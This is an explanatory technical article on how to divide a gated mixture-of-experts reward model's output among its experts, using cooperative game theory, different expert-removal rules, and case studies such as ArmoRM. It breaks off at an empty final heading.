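# Attributing reward to the interacting components of a reward model

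## What does it mean for experts to contribute non-additively?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number for how good the answer is. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well. Some reward models contain several components, called experts, that each produce their own score or representation of the answer, and another component that combines these into one reward. Attributing the reward means stating how much of the final number each expert accounts for. This is easy when the experts' effects add up, but much harder when one expert's effect depends on which others are present. Researchers in cooperative game theory, the mathematics of groups that produce something together, have studied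 this difficulty since the 1950s.

### How a reward model learns from pairs of answers

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers collect comparisons instead. An annotator reads a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns such choices into scores. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, each answer has a hidden positive strength, and a judge prefers answer A to answer B with a probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If we write each strength as e^r, where the score r may be any number, the probability becomes

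P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to win, and an answer that scores 2 beats one that scores 1 about 73% of the time.

Training usually starts from an existing language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. For each pair in the data, the training program adjusts the model to reduce the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This loss is about 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by one point and about 1.31 when it trails by one, so the adjustments push the chosen answer's score up relative to the rejected one's. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores, adding five points to every score would not change any predicted preference. A reward therefore has no natural zero, and an expert's contribution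 has to be measured from a stated baseline.

### Why some reward models have several experts

A single score assumes a single standard of quality, but people's standards differ. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) proved in *MiCRo* that when preferences come from a mixture of groups, a single Bradley-Terry model has an error that a richer reward function cannot remove, and that this error grows as the groups' preferences move apart. Suppose half the annotators prefer answer A with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. The best single score difference is then zero, which predicts a probability of 0.5 and is wrong for both halves.

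In *DMoERM*, Quan (2024) had more practical reasons for building a reward model as a mixture of experts, in which a gate divides inputs among several sub-models. First, training on data for one task can hurt performance on another. A reward model trained only on role-play data ranked 56.7% of role-play test pairs correctly, compared with 52.0% for one trained on role-play, chitchat and text creation together. The differences were small but in the same direction for all three tasks. Second, preference data is noisy. Annotators typically agree on only 60 to 75% of comparisons, partly because an answer may be better in one respect and worse in another. Quan found that they agreed more often when they judged one capability at a time, such as readability or logic.

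Another motive for splitting a reward into components is to make it easier to interpret. If a reward model returns only one number, its developers can't tell from that number whether the model is rewarding length instead of helpfulness. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built ArmoRM, which predicts ratings on 19 named objectives, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small gating network then weights each objective according to the prompt. The researchers argued that fixed weights would be too rigid, because safety should count heavily on a prompt that could easily draw out a dangerous answer and much less on a maths problem. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model they built it on.

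The standard gated reward model has the form

r(x, y) = Σₖ pₖ(x) · rₖ(x, y).

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, rₖ(x, y) is the score from expert k, and pₖ(x) is the gate weight, the number the gate assigns to expert k for this prompt. (Many papers call the gate a router and its outputs routing weights.) The weights are never negative and sum to 1. They depend only on the prompt, so two answers to the same prompt get the same weights. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, trained a model of this kind with five experts, then inferred each expert's role from the prompts on which the gate gave it a high weight. When a user asked whether to crack garlic ten minutes before cooking, the gate assigned 0.877 to the cooking expert and 0.123 to one of the two experts for academic questions. If the cooking expert scored an answer at 2 and the academic expert scored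 it at −1 (these two scores are invented), the reward would be 0.877 × 2 − 0.123 × 1, or about 1.63.

Other designs replace the weighted sum. Quan's model feeds the experts' internal representations, before they become scores, into a small neural network that computes the reward, because different capabilities may be correlated and the network can learn how. *CSPF* (2026) argues more generally that a method that selects, routes or averages finished scores has limited ability to model how the experts interact.

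### Where non-additivity comes from

The gated reward is a sum with one term per expert. If the gate weights stay fixed when an expert is removed, the experts contribute additively, because the reward loses exactly that expert's term regardless of which others are active. But the gate may instead redistribute the removed expert's weight among the remaining experts, which makes their contributions non-additive, so the choice of how to remove an expert has large consequences. Contributions can also be non-additive when a fusion network makes one expert's representation affect the reward only if another's is present.

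Whether experts contribute additively also depends on which output is measured. If two experts each add 2 to the score difference between answers A and B, together they add 4, so they are additive in the score. But either one alone raises the probability that A wins from 50% to 88%, a gain of 38 points. Together they raise it to 98%, a gain of 48 points rather than the 76 that addition would give, so their effects on the predicted preference overlap heavily.

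That overlap comes from the curve of the logistic function. A better reason to expect interactions is that the human judgments reward models are trained to imitate may well contain them. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) studies how evaluators combine scores on separate criteria into an overall rating. Researchers commonly assume a weighted sum. Kitch and Shah assumed only that the overall rating never falls when a criterion score rises, and proved that for some rules that meet this condition, the best weighted sum does as badly as random guessing, up to a constant factor. The same holds for models that apply a separate nonlinear function to each criterion score before adding. With unevenly sampled data, a researcher who fits a weighted sum can conclude that the less important of two criteria is the more important one.

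Those are worst cases, and the evidence from real ratings is milder. On Tripadvisor hotel ratings, Kitch and Shah's more flexible method cut their estimate of the avoidable error by as much as 69% compared with linear regression, but the benefit was modest relative to the noise in the ratings. A poor linear fit also doesn't establish that criteria interact, because a rule can be nonlinear in one criterion and still add across criteria. Kitch and Shah give a hypothetical example of interaction in peer review. If reviewers find novel ideas most useful when they are well motivated and well presented, a higher contribution score may help a paper more when its soundness score is also high.

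### Coalitions, values and Möbius coefficients

We can describe this using cooperative game theory, with the experts as players. A coalition is a subset of the experts that stays active while the others are absent, so n experts form 2ⁿ coalitions, including the empty one and the full set. The value function v gives the model's output v(S) when only coalition S is active. Because rewards have no natural zero, we can subtract the empty coalition's output from every value so that v(∅) = 0. The function need not satisfy any other constraints, and it may rise or fall as experts join. *A Characterized Softmax for Distributing Standing Across Multiple Affiliations* (2026) points out that v specifies how much each group produces but not how the group should split it.

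A value function is additive when every coalition's value is the sum of its members' separate values. Experts contribute non-additively when they add more together than the sum of their separate values (synergy), or less because they overlap (redundancy). Both can occur in one model, between different pairs of experts.

For two experts, it is enough to compare v(12) with v(1) + v(2), where v(12) is short for the value of the coalition of experts 1 and 2. With three experts we also have to separate what the trio adds from what its pairs had already added. The Möbius coefficient m(S) does this. It is, in the words of *Top-$k$ Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026), the part that the members of a group "create jointly and no proper subset" creates. Game theorists also call it the Harsanyi dividend, after the economist John Harsanyi. For a single expert it is just the expert's value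 alone. For a pair it is m(12) = v(12) − v(1) − v(2), so a positive coefficient means synergy between the two and a negative one redundancy. In general,

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T), summed over every subset T of S,

where |S| is the number of experts in S. The signs alternate because subtracting the values of all the pairs from that of a trio takes away each single expert twice, and the formula has to put one back. To return from coefficients to values, one only adds:

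v(S) = Σ m(T), summed over every subset T of S.

*A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics* (2026) proves that the two formulas match by substituting the second into the first and collecting the terms for each group T. If T has k fewer members than S, its coefficient m(T) has a total weight of (1 − 1)^k. This weight is zero unless k is zero, so only m(S) remains. The values and the coefficients therefore hold the same information, and a value function with v(∅) = 0 is additive exactly when every coefficient for two or more experts is zero.

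*Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas et al., 2024) computes these coefficients for a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, treating the words of a review as the players. In "Her acting never fails to impress", the words "never" and "fails" each have a strongly negative coefficient, but the pair has a strongly positive one. The whole sentence scores +0.98, and masking "never" lowers the score to −0.96. A full calculation needs the model's output for all 2ⁿ subsets of the n players, which is infeasible for a prompt of thousands of words. Reward models usually require fewer evaluations. Five experts give 32 coalitions for each answer, although ArmoRM's 19 objectives would give 524,288.

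### A model with three experts

Suppose a reward model scores one answer to one prompt with three experts. Expert 1 judges the use of citations, expert 2 factual grounding, and expert 3 clarity. The numbers below are invented, but the dependence in them is realistic. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* that credit for using evidence should shrink when factual grounding fails, which a flat weighted sum of criteria ignores.

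| Active experts | Value v | Möbius coefficient m |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (citations) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (grounding) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 (clarity) | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 9 | 3 |

The coefficients break the values into parts. Citations alone add 0 points, grounding alone adds 1 and clarity alone adds 2. Citations and grounding together add 4 more points, because citations are useful only when the facts are correct. (Strictly, v(1) = 0 describes the model without the grounding expert, not an answer with wrong facts. Without that expert, the model has no sign that the facts are correct, so citations add nothing.) Citations and clarity have no joint effect as a pair. Grounding and clarity overlap because a plain, specific sentence raises both scores, so the model subtracts 1 point that it would otherwise count twice. An answer that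 is cited, grounded and clear gets 3 points beyond those from the single experts and pairs. The total is 0 + 1 + 2 + 4 + 0 − 1 + 3 = 9.

The −1 for grounding and clarity is their interaction when no other expert is active. When expert 1 (citations) is also active, adding grounding brings 5 points and adding clarity brings 2, but adding both brings 9, which is 2 more than the sum of 7. The pair is therefore redundant on its own but synergistic alongside citations, so calling it "redundant" requires specifying which other experts are active.

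The table gives several correct answers to how much of the reward of 9 is due to expert 1. Expert 1 earns 0 alone, adds 4 when it joins expert 2, and adds 0 when it joins expert 3. Removing it from the full set lowers the reward by 7, from 9 to 2. These figures differ because only 3 of the 9 points come from single experts. The other 6 are the net effect of groups, and expert 1 belongs to the groups with the two largest effects, 4 and 3. Crediting it with all 7 of those points would leave none of them for expert 2, even though the same 7 points also disappear when expert 2 is removed. Splitting the 4 evenly seems fair, but a split that favours expert 2 may also be fair, because facts are worth something without citations, while citations are worth nothing without facts.

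More measurement would not help, because the table already lists the model's output for every possible set of active experts, and no entry shows how to divide the 4 among the experts. In an additive model, each expert would add its own fixed amount to every coalition, so any rule that averages those additions would return that amount. This model is not additive, so expert 1's share depends on the rule used to divide the output that experts produce jointly, and the value function does not determine that rule.

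## What counts as removing an expert?

To fill in a table of coalition values, a researcher has to run the model with some of its experts missing. A trained reward model has no setting for this, so the researcher has to choose how to remove them. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 methods that explain a model by removing parts of its input are each defined by three choices: how to remove a part, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarise the measurements. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, formalised these choices for methods that assign a number to each part or group of parts.

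Both works are about input features, but the same reasoning applies to experts. The removal rule and the measured output determine the value function v, and a credit rule such as the Shapley value divides credit using only v. The same trained model, with the same gate weights and scores, can therefore be additive under some choices of removal rule and output but not others.

### Zeroing and rescaling

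As an invented example, suppose a gate gives three experts the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on a prompt with two candidate answers, A and B. The experts' score contrasts (score for A minus score for B) are 2, −1 and 4. Multiplying each weight by its score contrast gives the contribution contrasts 1.2, −0.3 and 0.4, which add up to 1.3, so the model prefers A by 1.3 points. In *Beyond Routing Weights*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) use contribution contrasts to work out what the experts in gated reward models do.

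The simplest way to remove an expert is zeroing, which sets its score to 0 for both answers and leaves the gate weights unchanged. Each coalition's value is then the sum of its members' contribution contrasts, so the game is additive. Zeroing measures how much each expert contributes to the actual margin between the answers. Its drawback is that the remaining experts' weights no longer sum to 1. Without expert 1 they sum to 0.4, a total this gate never produced in training.

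Rescaling divides the remaining weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1:

v(S) = Σ pₖdₖ / Σ pₖ, with both sums over the experts k in S,

where pₖ is the gate weight and dₖ the score contrast. For experts 2 and 3 this gives (−0.3 + 0.4) / 0.4 = 0.25. An expert on its own gets the full weight of 1, so its value is just its score contrast. Rescaling measures what the remaining experts would conclude if the gate had only them to divide its weight among, in the same proportions as before.

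The total weight now stays within the trained range, but the weights of individual experts may not. Expert 3's weight rises from 0.1 to 1 when it is alone. Training corrects an expert's scores on a pair of answers in proportion to its gate weight, so it has done little to correct expert 3 on prompts like this one. Expert 3's contrast of 4 may therefore be uninformative.

The two rules also remove different things. Most gates compute their weights with a softmax, which raises e to the power of each expert's raw number, called a logit, and divides each result by the total. Rescaling gives the weights that the softmax would produce without the removed expert's logit. Under zeroing, that logit stays in the denominator and keeps the other weights lower. Gevaert and Saeys require that the output after a removal not depend on the removed part. Rescaling meets this condition for both the expert's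 score and its logit, but zeroing meets it only for the score. Zeroing is still a legitimate rule, but it treats the expert as its score alone.

The table below adds a third game with the same experts but a different output. It records only the decision, with a value of 1 if the active experts prefer A and 0 otherwise. The empty coalition prefers neither answer, so its value is 0.

| Active experts | Contrast, zeroing | Contrast, rescaling | Decision |
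|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.3 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.6 | 2.29 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1 |

In the zeroing game, every Möbius coefficient for a group is zero. In the rescaling game, the coefficients are −3.71 for experts 1 and 3, −2.75 for experts 2 and 3, and 2.76 for all three. The coefficient for experts 1 and 2 happens to be zero because 0.3 × 2 and 0.6 × −1 cancel. No expert's score depends on any other expert's score in this model, so these interactions come entirely from the shared denominator. If all three experts had a contrast of 2, every non-empty coalition would have a value of 2. The first expert to join would add 2 and the others would add nothing, so rescaling would make experts that merely agree look completely redundant.

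### When the two rules must agree on the answer

The zeroing and rescaling columns have the same sign in every row, as they always do when the gate takes only the prompt as input. Let P(S) be the total gate weight of the active experts. Rescaling divides the reward of each answer by P(S). The gate weights don't depend on the answer, so P(S) is the same for A and B, and the rescaled contrast is the zeroed contrast divided by P(S). Softmax weights are always positive, so P(S) is positive for every non-empty coalition, and dividing by it doesn't change the sign. Both rules therefore give the same preferred answer for every coalition, and the decision column is correct for both.

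Removing an expert can still change the preferred answer. For example, with Expert 2 alone, the preferred answer is B under both rules. Sharing out the removed weight can't change the answer any further, but it does change the size of the contrast, so the two rules can give different preference probabilities.

The proof fails if the gate also takes the answer as input, because each answer then has its own total weight. Suppose that after a removal, the active experts' weights total 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, and their weighted scores sum to 1.0 for A and 0.9 for B. Zeroing leaves these sums unchanged, so A scores higher. Rescaling divides each sum by its total weight, which gives 2.0 for A and 3.0 for B, so B scores higher. With such a gate, a report that removing an expert changed the model's preference is incomplete unless it states the removal rule.

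### Substituting an average output

Rewards have no natural zero, so replacing a missing score with 0 is arbitrary. A common alternative is to replace the removed expert's output with its average over some reference data. This measures how much the expert's output for this answer differs from its usual output. The average is usually closer than zero to the values that the rest of the model received in training, but it may not match the expert's output for any real answer.

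In a gated sum whose weights depend only on the prompt, the value that replaces a removed expert's score affects single rewards but not contrasts between answers. Suppose expert 3 has a weight of 0.1 and scores answer A at 12 and answer B at 8, and its average score is 9. Replacing its score with zero lowers A's reward by 1.2 and B's by 0.8. Replacing it with the average lowers A's reward by 0.3 and raises B's by 0.1. The margin between the answers falls by 0.4 either way, because any constant that replaces both scores cancels. This is a good reason to explain contrasts rather than single rewards. The constant doesn't cancel if the gate's weights depend on the answer, or if a fusion network processes the experts' outputs nonlinearly.

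The baseline also determines which parts count as already absent. Gevaert and Saeys illustrate this with the function max(x₁, x₂) and a baseline of zero. At the input (0, 2), removing the first variable never changes the output, because its value already equals the baseline. At (1, 2), removing it lowers the output by 1 if the second variable is absent and changes nothing if the second variable is present. Similarly, when the baseline is an expert's average score, an expert that scores an answer exactly at its average gets no credit for that answer's reward, even if the score was well founded.

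### Letting a sparse gate choose a replacement

A sparse gate uses only the k experts with the highest weights, so when one of them is removed, another takes its place. *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking* (2026) describes the usual method, which sets the removed expert's logit to a large negative number before the gate selects experts. This leaves the expert's parameters unchanged, so the removal is reversible. The paper also tests a softer version that subtracts only 2 or 5 from the logit. In our example with all three experts active, subtracting 2 from expert 1's logit would reduce its weight from 0.60 to about 0.17, which weakens the expert without removing it.

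Suppose our gate keeps the top two experts and rescales their weights to sum to 1. The intact model weights experts 1 and 2 at 0.67 and 0.33, and prefers A by 1.0. If we remove expert 2, expert 3 takes its place, the weights become 0.86 and 0.14, and the preference for A rises to 2.29. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (Tseng, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) splits a change like this into two parts. Substitution is the effect of swapping the removed expert for its replacement, and renormalisation is the effect of reweighting the experts that stay. Of the rise of 1.29, substitution accounts for 0.90 and renormalisation for 0.38. Within the substitution part, 0.33 comes from losing expert 2's contribution towards B and 0.57 from gaining expert 3's contribution towards A.

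Removal with replacement therefore measures how much the model depends on this expert given the available substitutes. That is useful for deciding which experts to delete to save memory, but it's an awkward measure of what the expert contributed. Removing expert 3 from the intact model changes nothing, since the gate wasn't using it, yet its scores affect the measured importance of the other two.

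The best evidence on how much the removal rule matters comes from mixture-of-experts language models, not reward models. These models have many layers, each with dozens of experts and a sparse gate. In *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026) disabled identical sets of experts under four removal rules. They zeroed the disabled experts, rescaled the remaining ones, or let the gate choose replacements with or without the model's usual weighting. They then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With half the experts disabled in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, zeroing raised perplexity from 9 to 17, while rescaling raised it to 258,622.

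This happens because the models weighted their experts differently during training. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's selected weights sum to less than 1, and each layer adds the experts' combined output to a running representation of the text. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 makes the experts' contribution too large, and the distortion can carry through later layers. The Granite and Qwen3 models were trained with selected weights that do sum to 1, and for them bringing in replacements without normalising the weights was the worst rule. On Granite-3.1-3B, rescaling (74) even did better than zeroing (113).

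Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *What We Keep of What We Forget*. They fixed which experts to delete and varied what replaced them. With half the experts gone from OLMoE, average accuracy on nine tasks was 49.1% when each removed expert's average output took its place. Replacement experts gave 51.5% if the weights kept their trained scale and 48.1% if the researchers rescaled them. Whether replacement experts beat average outputs therefore depended on the scaling, a choice that many papers leave implicit. Keeping the trained scale worked better on all four models they tested at this level of pruning.

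A result from Qwen3 complicates that rule of thumb. Qwen3 normalises the weights of its selected experts, but *Post-Trained MoE Can Skip Half Experts via Self-Distillation* (2026) found that rescaling the remaining weights lowered accuracy in a version that had learned to skip some of its selected experts. The suggested reason is that the original total weight was calibrated for the full selected set, so giving all of it to fewer experts inflates their output.

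We shouldn't expect collapses of this size in a reward model that adds weighted scores. No layers follow the sum, so a wrong scale only stretches or shrinks the margin. The danger is greater for designs like Quan's, described above, in which a neural network turns the experts' representations into a reward. Zeros or oversized vectors may be unlike anything that network received in training, in which case its output would partly reflect how unusual the inputs are.

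### The gate as a component

The games so far treat the gate as fixed and divide credit only among the experts. But the gate is also trained, and expert 1's contribution of 1.2 depends as much on its weight of 0.6 as on its score contrast of 2. If we make the gate a player and set the weight to zero when it is absent, the gate alone produces 0 × 0.6 = 0, the expert alone produces 0 × 2 = 0, and the two together produce 1.2. *The Weighted Möbius Score* (Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2023) shows the general pattern for polynomials: when absent inputs are zero, a term such as βx₁x₂ belongs entirely to the pair. The zeroing game is therefore additive when only the experts are players, but when the gate is also a player, the entire contrast is made up of joint effects between the gate and individual experts.

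Zero is a strange baseline for a gate, however, because a softmax can't give every expert a weight of zero. Equal weights are a more natural way to represent a gate that doesn't distinguish between experts. With a baseline weight w₀ and a baseline contrast d₀, the product separates into three parts:

wd − w₀d₀ = (w − w₀)d₀ + w₀(d − d₀) + (w − w₀)(d − d₀).

The three parts on the right are the gate's own effect, the expert's own effect and their joint effect. If we keep d₀ = 0, meaning an absent expert rates the two answers equally, the gate still has no effect of its own, but the experts now do. With w₀ = 1/3 for all three experts, the example becomes:

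| Expert | Expert's own effect | Joint effect with the gate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 1.20 |
| 2 | −0.33 | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| 3 | 1.33 | −0.93 | 0.40 |
| All | 1.67 | −0.37 | 1.30 |

With equal weights, the margin in favor of A would be 1.67. The gate reduces it to 1.30, mainly by giving expert 3 little weight. The zero baseline doesn't show this, because it credits the gate with part of expert 3's 0.4 even though the gate reduced expert 3's contribution.

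A non-zero d₀ also gives the gate an effect of its own. If expert 1's baseline contrast were 0.5, its total of 1.2 would exceed the baseline product by 1.03, of which 0.13 would belong to the gate, 0.50 to the expert and 0.40 to the two jointly. A researcher could also use the gate's average weights over many prompts as the baseline, so that the credit describes what the gate does differently on this prompt. None of these baselines is correct for every purpose, but each gives the gate's credit a definite meaning, which it lacks without a baseline.

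### Which output to explain

Even with zeroing and a fixed gate, the experts' effects on the probability that A wins are not additive, because the logistic function σ is curved. Expert 1 alone raises this probability by 26.9 points, from 50% to 76.9%, and expert 3 alone raises it by 9.9 points, to 59.9%. Together they raise it to 83.2%, so expert 3 adds only 6.3 points once expert 1 is active. Expert 2, which favours B, lowers the probability by 7.4 points on its own but by only 5.8 alongside expert 1. As a result, experts 1 and 3 look redundant because they agree, and experts 1 and 2 look synergistic because they disagree. Anyone who finds interactions in preference probabilities should therefore check whether they remain in the reward contrasts.

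The same model may also contain two different preference probabilities. Wang and colleagues compute the final reward as a weighted sum of scores, which gives A a probability of σ(1.3), or 79%. But they train the model with a different formula, which converts each expert's score contrast into a probability first and then averages these with the gate weights:

Σ pₖσ(dₖ) = 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.27 + 0.1 × 0.98 ≈ 0.71.

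This second probability is additive if an absent expert is assigned a probability of 50%. The three experts then contribute 22.8, −6.9 and 4.8 percentage points relative to 50%. The two formulas can favor different answers. If one expert has a weight of 0.6 and a contrast of 2, and another has a weight of 0.4 and a contrast of −4, the weighted sum favors B by 0.4, while the averaged probability gives A a 54% chance. Unlike the weighted sum, the averaged probability limits how much one very confident expert can affect the result.

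In language models too, an expert's importance depends on which effect of removing it the researcher measures. Tseng and colleagues' method minimises the square of the removed experts' combined contribution. Squaring a sum such as a + b produces the extra term 2ab, so pairs of experts matter to this objective even though the layer only adds their outputs. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, zeroed one expert at a time and measured both how far the model's internal representation moved and how much worse its prediction of the next token became. Zeroing an expert can move the representation a lot and barely affect the prediction, because later computation may compensate for the change.

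The decision is the coarsest output. In the table above, it equals 1 exactly when expert 1 or expert 3 is active. Either is sufficient without the other, so the two are entirely redundant, and expert 2 has no effect in any coalition. The decision doesn't show how small some margins are. With only experts 2 and 3 active, the margin for A under zeroing is just 0.1, and the decision would reverse if expert 2's contrast were −1.5 instead of −1.

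Wang and colleagues measure how removing an expert affects the model's decision. Their removal flip rate is the share of an expert's most characteristic examples on which removing it changes the model's preferred answer. Because their gate takes only the prompt as input, zeroing and rescaling give the same flip rate. But in our example, removing any one of the three experts causes no flip, even though expert 1 supplies 1.2 of the 1.3 points in A's favour.

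## Do gate weights show what an expert contributes?

Gate weights alone don't show what an expert contributes, although they are the easiest numbers to read off a gated reward model and sum to 1 like shares of the decision. A gate weight is only one of the two factors in an expert's contribution contrast, and it doesn't depend on the answers. In the three-expert example above, the weights were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the contribution contrasts were 1.2, −0.3 and 0.4. Expert 3 moved the margin more than expert 2 did, with a third of the weight. Expert 2 also moved the margin towards the answer that lost, which its weight can't show because a softmax produces only positive numbers.

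Those numbers are invented. How much gate weights mislead in practice depends on what trained gates and experts are like, and most of the evidence on that dates from 2026.

### ArmoRM and its verbosity correction

ArmoRM, released in 2024, was an early attempt to use gate weights to explain a reward as well as compute it. In a post introducing it, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) described a reward that a developer could split into, for example, 40% for helpfulness and 60% for length, and then correct by removing the length part. Each of the 19 experts predicts a rating that human annotators or a language model had given under a written rubric, so the experts had names before training began. Wang and colleagues then trained the gate on ten collections of answer pairs with the rest of the model fixed.

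Helpfulness appears twice, however, because 200 annotators in the United States rated it in one dataset and GPT-4 rated it in another. The team kept such near-duplicates separate, since the judges followed different rubrics. A weight of 0.1 on one of the two therefore doesn't mean that the total weight on helpfulness was 0.1.

Length caused a bigger complication. Most of the scores rose with the verbosity score, and a gate whose weights can't be negative has no way to cancel that. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from every objective before applying the gate:

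rₖ′ = rₖ − λₖ · r_verbose.

They chose each λₖ so that the corrected score had no correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback, a large dataset of rated answers. The final reward is the gate-weighted sum of the corrected scores. Multiplied out, it is

reward = Σ pₖrₖ − (Σ pₖλₖ) · r_verbose,

where pₖ is the gate weight of objective k. The verbosity score now enters the reward through every objective that has any weight.

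A small invented case shows what this does to credit. Suppose the gate puts 0.6 on helpfulness, 0.4 on correctness and practically nothing on verbosity, and the two λ values are 0.5 and 0.25. The verbosity score then has a coefficient of −(0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25) = −0.4. An objective with no gate weight counts as heavily as correctness does, in the opposite direction. Now let answer A lead answer B by 0.3 on helpfulness, 0.3 on correctness and 0.4 on verbosity:

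| Objective | Gate weight | Credit using original scores | Credit using corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Correctness | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Verbosity | 0 | −0.16 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Both columns sum to the correct total, and with a fixed gate both describe an additive game. They differ in what counts as an expert. If the helpfulness expert is the corrected score, removing it also removes its part of the length penalty, so it contributes 0.06. If the expert is the original score, the penalty is attributed to verbosity and helpfulness contributes 0.18. The gate weights are the same in both cases and don't match the shares of the total in either column. With corrected scores, correctness contributes more than helpfulness despite its lower weight.

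The model's download page, RLHFlow's *ArmoRM Llama3 8B v0.1*, gives a real example in which a user asked for synonyms of "beautiful". After the correction, the three largest coefficients in magnitude were 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for instruction following. The gate can't produce negative weights, so the minus sign comes from the correction. Oddly, code complexity has the largest coefficient even though the prompt contains no code. That expert may have learned some general feature of answers that is useful elsewhere, and if so, its name is a poor guide to its role on this prompt. An expert's contribution is its corrected coefficient multiplied by its score. The verbosity score for this answer was about 0.36, so verbosity lowered the reward by about 0.04.

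The coefficients also change from prompt to prompt, so no single set describes the model. Some tools in *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the internals of reward models, nevertheless need one direction in the model's representation that stands for a higher reward. For ArmoRM, they use the unweighted average of the 19 objectives' directions, which leaves out the gate. According to the paper, this approximation is acceptable because any single direction presented as including the gate would be misleading.

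### When the experts are much the same

ArmoRM's experts differ because they learn from different ratings. Other gated reward models learn their experts from choices between two answers, and nothing in that data forces the experts to differ. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* examines what such models learn. The experiments used Reddit questions with pairs of replies, with the questions sorted into academic, professional, cooking and fiction categories. Models with five experts were trained on 36,000 pairs without seeing the categories. Each expert was a single linear layer on top of a frozen reward model. All the models had the same architecture, so any difference between them came from the training objective.

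They compared the conventional objective with two others. One, from Shen and colleagues' mixture model MiCRo, encourages even gate weights. The other adds three penalties to the conventional objective. A sparsity penalty pushes the gate to concentrate its weight on a few experts for each prompt. A balance penalty keeps the gate from favoring the same expert for every prompt. A diversity penalty discourages the experts' score contrasts from rising and falling together.

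| Training | Evenness of gate weights | Correlation between experts | Purity | Specialisation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.996 | 0.59 | 60.8% | −0.4 | 72.9% |
| MiCRo | 1.000 | 0.53 | 50.3% | 0.2 | 72.6% |
| With penalties | 0.157 | 0.01 | 84.8% | 5.6 | 70.2% |

Evenness is the entropy of the gate weights on a prompt, scaled so that 1 means equal weights and 0 means one expert has all the weight. Purity is the share of an expert's 50 highest-weighted questions that belong to the category most typical of that expert. Specialisation is an expert's lead over the average expert in its own category, in percentage points.

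In the conventional model, the gate has almost no effect. An evenness of 0.996 means that all five experts get weights close to 0.2, and the experts are no better than average where the gate gives them more weight. The penalties change this, but accuracy is 2 to 3 points lower than in the other two mixtures. The resulting model is about as accurate as an ordinary single-score reward model, which got 70.7% right.

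Gate weights can be misleading even when they are sparse, according to the team's tests of each penalty separately, though these were based on single training runs. When the team kept the sparsity and balance penalties but dropped the diversity penalty, evenness fell to 0.09, so nearly all the weight on each prompt went to one expert, and which expert that was varied by prompt. These weights suggest a clean division of labour. Yet the correlation between experts was 0.78, higher than in the conventional model, and purity was 43%, little better than the 41% of test questions that were academic. The experts score answers in much the same way, so it hardly matters which one the gate picks.

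High purity can also mislead. The highest purity in these tests, 92%, came from a model whose gate had collapsed and gave almost all the weight to a single expert on nearly every prompt. Because purity depends only on how questions rank by an expert's weight, an expert can have high purity even if its weight is tiny on all its top-ranked questions.

The most accurate expert also doesn't reliably get the largest weight. In one model trained with all three penalties, the expert with the highest average weight on academic questions (0.36) judged 65.8% of them correctly, while the fiction expert, with an average weight of 0.24, judged 69.5% correctly. Professional questions had a similar mismatch, and Wang and colleagues think this mismatch accounts for most of the lost accuracy.

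On a larger and more varied preference dataset, the team trained 20 experts and had a language model describe each one from the 20 prompts with the highest gate weights. Specialisation averaged 15 points, compared with almost none for the conventional model, so the gate weights did identify areas where the experts were strong. But the descriptions cover only the prompts. One of them, "requests assistance with illegal, harmful, or sexually explicit activities", had one of the highest correlations with its expert's gate weights (0.62), but it leaves out whether the expert rewards refusing or complying, which is most of what a developer would want to know. Wang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that a gate that reads only the prompt can show which prompts an expert is used for, but not how it judges the responses.

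### Changing the weights on purpose

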